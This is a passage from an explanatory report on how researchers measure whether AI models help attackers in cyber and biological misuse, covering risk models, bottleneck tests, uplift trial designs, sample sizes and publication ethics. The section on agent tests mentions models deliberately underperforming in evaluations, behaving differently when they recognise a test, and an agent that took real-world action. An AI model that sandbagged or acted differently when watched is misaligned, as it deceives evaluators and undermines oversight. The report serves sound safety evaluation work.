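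For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. On the ransomware model, where the researchers could compare the two methods, the AI's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, its estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. Overall, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the AI's.

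A computer combines the estimates by repeatedly drawing a value for every quantity from one expert's ranges and calculating the harm. This gives a distribution of possible results instead of a single number. The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine models. Expected harm fell in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies.

Part of that fall is probably an artefact. Suppose the damage without AI is most likely to be $1 million but has a 10 per cent chance of being $20 million, so the average is $2.9 million. If an estimator then puts the damage with AI at $1.2 million and gives almost no range, the most likely damage rises but the average falls by more than half. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often left out extreme values in this way.

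The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities, and they don't include defenders' responses to AI. Neither set of tests measures social engineering, the manipulation of people that phishing depends on. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. For now, such a model is mainly useful for helping people who disagree about the total find out which quantity they disagree about.

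### Finding the costly steps

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had proposed a different way to interpret test results earlier in 2025. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) looks for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that take attackers the most time, effort and expertise, or that are hardest to repeat against many targets. An AI that makes a bottleneck much easier to get through could change who can carry out an attack and how often.

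Suppose an attack takes a person 100 hours: 60 for the first stage, 30 for the second and 10 for the third. An AI that does the third stage instantly saves 10 hours. One that instantly does nine-tenths of the first stage saves 54, leaving the second stage as the longest. An AI with an excellent test score may therefore save attackers little time if the skill tested was never a large part of the work.

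The DeepMind researchers chose their bottlenecks using several sources, including more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks. They then commissioned 50 challenges to test the skills involved. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model now long out of date, solved 12. It did best on skills such as avoiding detection (40 per cent) and worst on exploiting software flaws (about 6 per cent).

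A year later, avoiding detection was also the most common category of activity among Anthropic's banned accounts, appearing in 84 per cent of them. This is one of the few cases where researchers can compare a test result with later behaviour, but it isn't strong evidence that the test predicts what attackers will do. The DeepMind team had chosen what to test partly by looking at how attackers already used AI, and attackers have always needed to avoid detection.

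Rodriguez and colleagues measured how often the model solved each challenge, but not how many hours or dollars it would save an attacker, which is the method's main gap. Their chart of potential savings is therefore a judgement based on success rates. Measuring the savings would require timing people on the same stages with and without AI. Even then, these savings alone wouldn't give the expected harm, which also depends on how many more people would attack. The method is more useful to a defender deciding which stage to make slow or expensive again.

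### Replacing guesses with measurements

Murray and colleagues write that researchers would ideally measure attack success with and without AI in controlled studies instead of relying on expert judgement. In the worked example, the experts guess that AI raises the chance of passing step 2 from 40 to 50 per cent. That guess combines how good the AI is at the step with how well attackers use it. A test with people and agents would measure the two separately.

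Suppose such a test finds that the agent alone passes step 2 in 70 per cent of runs, novices directing it pass in 45 per cent and professionals directing it pass in 80 per cent. The operator contribution is −25 percentage points for novices and +10 for professionals. The table shows the effect on expected harm if everything else in the example stays the same.

| Who carries out step 2 | Chance of passing | Expected annual harm |
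|---|---|---|
| Experts' original guess | 50% | $38.6 million |
| Novices directing the agent | 45% | $34.7 million |
| Agent alone | 70% | $54.1 million |
| Professionals directing the agent | 80% | $61.8 million |

If the attackers are novices, the original guess is slightly too high at first, but it becomes much too low once they learn to let the agent work without interfering. An expert who sees only the agent's test score cannot tell which case applies.

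RAND's results for novices, technical participants and an agent could be used in such a model. Modellers couldn't insert the success rates directly, because nobody defended RAND's targets, while the no-AI estimates come from attacks on real organisations. They could apply the relative change in success rates instead, but only by assuming that AI helps as much against a defended target as against an undefended one. Murray and colleagues consider a realistic trial impossible for the most capable state attackers, so models of those attackers will continue to depend on judgement.

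Trials could also improve the estimate of attempts per attacker by recording how much human time each attack takes. If AI cuts that time from 20 hours to one, a criminal who works 1,000 hours a year has time for 1,000 attempts instead of 50. The real increase would probably be smaller. The simulated experts in the nine models predicted that the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure would limit attempts, and a trial with volunteers would not measure either limit. Estimates of how many people would take up hacking because AI made it easier will have to come from field data.

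## Comparing the designs and their validity problems

To replace an expert's guess with a measurement, researchers need to know how much of a result is due to the AI and how much to the person using it. The main studies differ widely in how well they separate the two. In the table, H means people without AI, HA means people with AI, and A means the AI alone.

| Study | Conditions | Who directed the AI | Form of AI | Match between HA and A | What the results can show |
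|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 tests (2024) | H, HA, A | Employees | Chatbot; agent | Same model, different tasks | Uplift mixed with practice |
| Phishing experiment (2024) | H, HA, A | Two researchers | Automated email software | Same tasks and models | The effect of light editing, very roughly |
| RAND's trial and the repeat by Sperisen and colleagues (2026) | H, HA, A | Novices and technical participants | Chatbot; agent | Same tasks, newer models for A | Uplift from 2025 chatbots, roughly |
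| Student competition (2026) | Mostly HA, A | Students | Chatbot; agents | Same tasks and models | A gap between teams and agents, partly due to software |
| NeuroGrid competition (2025) | H, HA | Teams that chose to use AI | Agents | No separate A | Which teams did better, but not why |
| Stanford network (2025) | H, A | Nobody | Agents | No HA | How agents ranked against professionals |
| Time-horizon studies (2025–26) | Expert times, A | Nobody | Agents | No HA | Progress of AI working alone |
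| Biology problems at a computer (2026) | H, HA, A | Novices | Chatbots | Mostly the same tasks and models | Uplift, and operator contribution on most task sets |
| Laboratory trial (2026) | H, HA | Novices | Chatbots | No A | Uplift, with a wide interval |

Only the phishing experiment and the computer-based biology study ran all three conditions with broadly the same tasks and models.

Wherever people with AI clearly did worse than the AI alone, they were using a chatbot. The few people who supervised an agent or edited its work did about as well as the agent alone, or better, though they weren't randomly assigned. This suggests that working through a chat window may have held people back more than their own judgement did. The chat window can't be the whole explanation, because the biology novices had little to copy and still usually scored below the best model.

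None of these studies randomly assigned novices to direct an agent, which is now an obvious way for a novice to attempt an attack. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) comes closest. It gave one novice an unfamiliar agent framework and compared this person's results on five hacking challenges with those of 29 earlier competitors. With only one participant, the study can't separate the effect of the software from the person's own ability. Even if the AI had no effect and the novice was no more able than the others, the novice would beat at least 22 of the 29 more than a quarter of the time. The challenges came from the previous year's competition, so the model may also have seen solutions in training.

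### A paired design

A better study would give people different forms of the same AI, then run that AI alone from the same starting point:

1. Write about 20 new tasks, from easy to hard so that a floor effect doesn't hide progress. Divide each into steps that earn partial credit. Use half the tasks now and keep the other half secret for repeats.
2. Test each participant's security skill and AI skill separately, and sort people into tiers.
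3. Within each tier, randomly assign people to work with no AI, a chatbot or an agent. Use one fixed version of one model for both the chatbot and the agent, and give everyone equal training with their tools.
4. Save the first instruction that each person in the agent group writes for each task. On the same day, give that instruction to a second copy of the agent and leave it alone, with the same time and spending limits.
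5. Log everything people do after the first instruction, including restarts, new information, changes of direction and decisions to stop.
6. Restore every machine from a clean copy between runs. Have graders score the steps without knowing which condition produced them.
7. When a new model appears, run it alone on the same tasks with the saved instructions. Use the secret tasks if the originals may have leaked, and recruit new people when the agent's results have changed substantially.

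The next table extends the main invented example from the beginning, treating the people in it as novices with a chatbot.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Novice without AI | 10% |
| Novice with a chatbot | 28% |
| Novice directing an agent | 50% |
| Agent left alone after a novice's first instruction | 60% |
| Agent left alone after an expert's first instruction | 70% |

In the original example, the operator contribution was −32 percentage points. The paired design splits this into −22 points from using a chatbot instead of an agent and −10 points from what novices did after starting the agent. It also shows that an expert's first instruction adds 10 points more than a novice's. Better software would remove the 22-point loss, and novices could avoid the 10-point loss by learning to leave the agent alone.

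Even with matched eight-hour limits, an agent that finishes in one hour could spend the other seven on further attempts, so researchers should report both its first attempt and its best result within the limit. People who expect to supervise an agent may also write a shorter first instruction than people who plan to walk away, which would make the unattended agent look weaker. Adding a group told to write one instruction and leave would reveal this effect but require more participants.

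### How many people the comparison needs

For a yes-or-no result, such as finishing an attack chain, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI, and *d* is the difference between them. With the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 0.84, so the first term is 7.85.

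On the easiest chain in RAND's trial, novices gained 18 percentage points. If their success rate rose from 40 to 58 per cent, each group would need *n* = 7.85 × (0.240 + 0.244) / 0.18², or about 117 people. A two-group trial with novices alone would therefore need about 234 people.

Technical participants gained 5 points, so the two tiers' uplift differed by 13 points. Suppose the technical participants' success rate rose from 60 to 65 per cent. Chance variation in all four groups now matters, so *n* = 7.85 × (0.240 + 0.244 + 0.240 + 0.228) / 0.13², or about 442 per group. That is about 1,770 people in total, more than 11 times as many as took part in the trial.

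Detecting the difference between tiers therefore takes about seven and a half times as many people as detecting the novices' uplift. Comparing four groups instead of two nearly doubles the chance variation, which nearly doubles the number of people needed in each group. The smaller effect (13 points instead of 18) nearly doubles that number again, and there are twice as many groups to fill.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that testing such a difference takes about four times as many people as testing the main effect. This holds when the difference between tiers is as large as the average uplift. If it is half as large, researchers need about 16 times as many people as for the main effect, because halving an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it.

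The paired design has three randomised conditions and two tiers, which makes six groups. With 117 people in each group, it would need 702 participants. A team that could afford only 157 would have about 26 per group, enough to measure only a very large effect. The team would do better to study only novices, in two groups of about 78, and spend the rest of its budget on agent runs.

A short test before the trial can also reduce the number of participants needed. If scores on this test correlate at 0.7 with later partial-credit scores, adjusting for the test scores removes about half the variance in the later scores (0.7² = 0.49), so the trial needs about half as many people.

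### Problems with human participants

Volunteers are imperfect substitutes for criminals. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the researchers who ran them. Seven of the studies concerned worst-case misuse, and most of the 16 recruited people who were easy to reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. Researchers can recruit several groups, such as students, IT workers and hobbyist hackers, and check whether they gain similar amounts from AI. Similar results would make it more plausible that criminals gain about as much, but each additional group needs a full sample.

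The tasks are also safe substitutes for harmful ones. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether uplift on one safe task predicts uplift on another. In their main text, they suggest requiring an *R*² above 0.25, meaning that one result explains more than a quarter of the variation in the other. In their appendix, they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6 per cent. Even the stricter check would require several trials, and researchers still couldn't verify the prediction on the harmful tasks themselves.

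Prizes for success can bring volunteers' motivation closer to a criminal's, but Paskov and colleagues point out that strong incentives may also encourage people in the control group to cheat by using AI.

AI looks less useful than it is when participants don't follow their group's rules on using it. Suppose AI raises the success rate by 18 percentage points among people who use it, but 20 per cent of the control group secretly use it and 10 per cent of the AI group never do. The measured uplift is then 18 × (0.9 − 0.2), or 12.6 points, and detecting it takes about twice as many participants as it would if everyone had complied. Researchers who know how many people in each group used AI can divide 12.6 by 0.7 to recover the 18 points, provided that group assignment affected results only through AI use.

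Locked computers, blocked websites and monitoring can reduce cheating, but they may also take away ordinary tools attackers would have. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested letting participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they used AI, and excluding the data of people who broke the rules. The trial guidelines instead keep everyone in the main analysis. This is safer because people who cheat may be more determined or more stuck than the rest, and excluding them can undo the balance created by random assignment.

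Researchers also have to decide how much AI training to give participants. One interviewee distinguished how well people use AI today from how well they might use it after several years of practice, and thought studies often confuse the two. Randomly assigning some of the AI users to extra training would measure the effect of practice directly. But it would add groups and weeks of work, and a few weeks of training can't reproduce years of experience.

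Attackers who work in teams can divide tasks in ways that individual participants can't, so a trial of individuals may miss part of the benefit of AI. Testing teams takes more participants because each team provides only one result. If teams succeeded at the same rates as individuals, each group would need 117 teams of three, or 351 people. When participants work individually in a shared room, someone with AI can pass useful advice to a neighbour without it. Separate schedules prevent this but make a trial longer.

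Models are also more likely to change during a long trial. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If everyone receives the update at the same time, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. Developers can solve this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version, though researchers then depend on the company whose product they are testing.

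The results may be out of date by the time they are published. The hacking trial's newest models were about nine months old at publication. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they would have almost quadrupled in that time. Running the newest model alone on the trial's tasks just before publication can cheaply update the AI-alone result, and replaying old conversations with that model can update part of the AI-assisted result.

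Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. This would need results from many comparable trials. Their review of published studies contains only nine uplift ratios, all from biology and covering several kinds of task, which is far too few to reliably predict uplift in hacking.

### Problems with agent tests

A model that saw a task's solution in training may solve it from memory. New tasks prevent this, but they take experts' time to write, and researchers may have to send them to a developer's servers to run the agent. Testers can estimate the effect of memory by comparing the agent's results on new and published tasks that people find equally difficult. If an agent solves 80 per cent of the published tasks and 60 per cent of the new ones, memory could explain up to 20 percentage points of the difference, although the new tasks may also have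 been harder for the agent for other reasons.

Experts can also inflate an agent's score by adjusting its instructions and tools as they watch it fail. They should make these changes on practice tasks and then leave the agent alone during the real test, although this may understate what a skilled attacker could do by adapting an agent to one particular target. They should also report how many hours they spent, since a novice may not be able to repeat their work.

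Testing many versions of an agent and reporting only the best creates another upward bias. If 12 equally good agents each had an even chance of solving each of 17 challenges, they would solve 8.5 on average, but the best would typically solve about 12 through luck alone. To avoid this, testers can use half of the tasks to choose the best agent and report its score on the other half. The estimate is then less certain because it rests on half as many tasks.

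An agent may also behave differently in a test than in a real attack. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations. A model could instead be bolder in a test because it treats the situation as a game. Even after investigating an agent that had taken real-world action, UK AISI couldn't be certain how far the agent had treated the situation as fictional.

Testers can run the same tasks with and without obvious signs that they are tests. About 390 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a 10-percentage-point difference in success rate, if the runs are independent. But testers can't be sure they have removed every sign, and the more realistic they make the environment, the more carefully they must isolate the agent from outside systems.

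### Where the guidance disagrees

Three publications from 2026 recommend ways to run or interpret uplift studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines for trials on any subject. Vaccaro and colleagues focus on harmful uses of AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, from researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, sets out rules for deciding whether a model gives non-experts "material uplift" in planning attacks with weapons of mass destruction.

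| | Trial guidelines | Vaccaro and colleagues | Threshold framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | People with and without AI | People with and without AI, and AI alone | People with and without AI |
| Participants | A clearly defined population, with planned comparisons by skill | No fixed skill level | People with little relevant training |
| Significance threshold | 0.005 for new claims | 0.05, with a 95% chance of detecting the effect | 0.05, corrected for the number of measures |
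| Effect that matters | Chosen in advance | Chosen in advance, for example a fivefold ratio | At least 10% of the scale |

The same result could lead to three different conclusions. Suppose a trial finds an 18-point uplift on one of 20 measures, with a p-value of 0.02. This is significant by the standard that Vaccaro and colleagues use, but at most suggestive under the trial guidelines. The threshold framework uses the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of measures, so 0.02 becomes 0.40 and the result doesn't count as material uplift.

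The disagreement comes from different views about which mistakes are worse. The trial guidelines are meant to prevent false claims from setting bad precedents in a new field. Vaccaro and colleagues consider it worse to miss a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm. A study just large enough to meet their standard has a 5 per cent chance of missing the effect it was designed to find. Applying the 0.005 threshold to the same study raises that chance to 21 per cent.

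Stricter standards also require more participants. In the earlier example of novices improving from 40 to 58 per cent, the usual standard requires about 234 people. Raising the chance of detection to 95 per cent increases this to about 390. Using the 0.005 threshold with an 80 per cent chance of detection requires about 400, and applying both stricter standards requires about 590.

There is also disagreement about how large an effect counts as dangerous. A rise in success from 1 to 8 per cent would exceed a fivefold threshold but not a threshold of 10 percentage points, while a rise from 50 to 65 per cent would exceed only the second. A fivefold threshold also makes sample sizes hard to plan, because the number of people needed depends on the starting rate. By the formula above, a 95 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 5 per cent requires about 470 people per group, but the same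 chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 50 per cent requires only about 28.

For decisions about releasing a model, it makes sense to follow Vaccaro and colleagues in treating moderate evidence of harm as a reason for safeguards and a larger study. The 0.005 threshold is better suited to general scientific claims about AI. For each threat, companies should choose the smallest uplift that would concern them and state it both in percentage points and as a ratio.

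A claim that a model is safe needs a different test. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, which checks whether the plausible effects all lie within limits set beforehand. In practice, the upper limit matters most for safety. If a company accepts any uplift below 10 points, the laboratory trial's interval of −10 to 7 points for completing all the core tasks would meet that limit, but an interval of −4 to 40 would not, even though both include zero. If novices succeed 40 per cent of the time and AI has no effect, showing that the uplift is below 10 points usually takes about 377 people per group, more than three times the number needed to detect an 18-point uplift.

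The threshold framework's own study had 527 participants in three groups. One group planned without AI on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second. Another planned only without AI, and the third only with AI. This let the researchers separate how AI helps people write a new plan from how it helps them improve an existing one. The other two publications don't make this distinction.

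However, nobody revised a plan without AI. The second day gave people four more hours, so their plans might have improved anyway, a problem that also affected Meta's employee study. The framework partly guards against this by requiring uplift in both comparisons, since the comparison of new plans uses separate groups. Having the second group revise its plans without AI would have solved the problem, but it would have taken another day of work.

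Requiring both comparisons to show an effect also makes it easier to miss a real one. If each had an 80 per cent chance of detecting it and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64 per cent of the time. A model that helped people improve plans but not create them would pass as safe under this rule.

The framework excludes skilled people because they could already plan an attack without AI. That suits a threshold about novices, but it leaves out the risk of AI helping well-resourced groups. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that these groups may gain less from AI in relative terms, yet even a modest improvement could matter more because they have specialist staff and equipment. The framework also has no AI-alone condition, so researchers can't tell how much of a good plan came from the participant.

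### Ethics and selective publication

An uplift trial may teach participants skills they could misuse. Researchers can reduce this risk by screening participants, using harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks and keeping all work inside a closed environment, but each precaution makes the study less like a real attack.

Some ordinary ethical advice can be harmful in this setting. The trial guidelines suggest offering the control group access to the AI after the study, which is fair if the AI helps with office work. But if the model has no safeguards, the offer would give more people the access that worried the researchers. Extra payment or training in defensive security would be better compensation for the control group.

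Agent tests can also harm people who never agreed to take part, for example if an agent reaches a real company's computers. Testers need isolated networks, continuous monitoring and a reliable way to stop a run. These measures add staff costs and may prevent the agent from using internet tools that an attacker would have.

The records of a study can be dangerous too. Participants in the threshold framework's study had 6,829 conversations with the model while writing attack plans. Other researchers would need such records to check the results fully, but publishing them could help an attacker.

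Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether published studies are typical. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine had been published, four were under review, and the researchers didn't expect to publish the other three because of security or commercial concerns. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine public evaluations of harmful tasks and found that four gave no sample size and only one shared its data. Four of the nine reported no uplift figure in the sources they reviewed and described their results as not significant, so readers can't tell whether the effects were small or the estimates were uncertain.

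Publishing only statistically significant results would exaggerate uplift. With 50 people per group and success rates near 40 per cent, a difference has to reach about 19 percentage points to be significant. If the true uplift were 5 points, every published study that found a benefit would report at least nearly four times that. But companies may prefer to publish reassuring results and keep alarming ones private for security reasons, which would make uplift look smaller. Nobody can tell from the published studies alone which bias is larger.

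Advance registration, which the laboratory trial used, limits selective reporting. The trial guidelines favour public registration and sharing all materials, including the prompts. Vaccaro and colleagues instead want government AI institutes to run a confidential register with independent reviewers. Confidential registration is better for the tasks and conversations in studies of attacks, though the public then has to trust the reviewers. Sample sizes, success rates and confidence intervals would give an attacker little practical help, so there is rarely a good reason to keep them secret.
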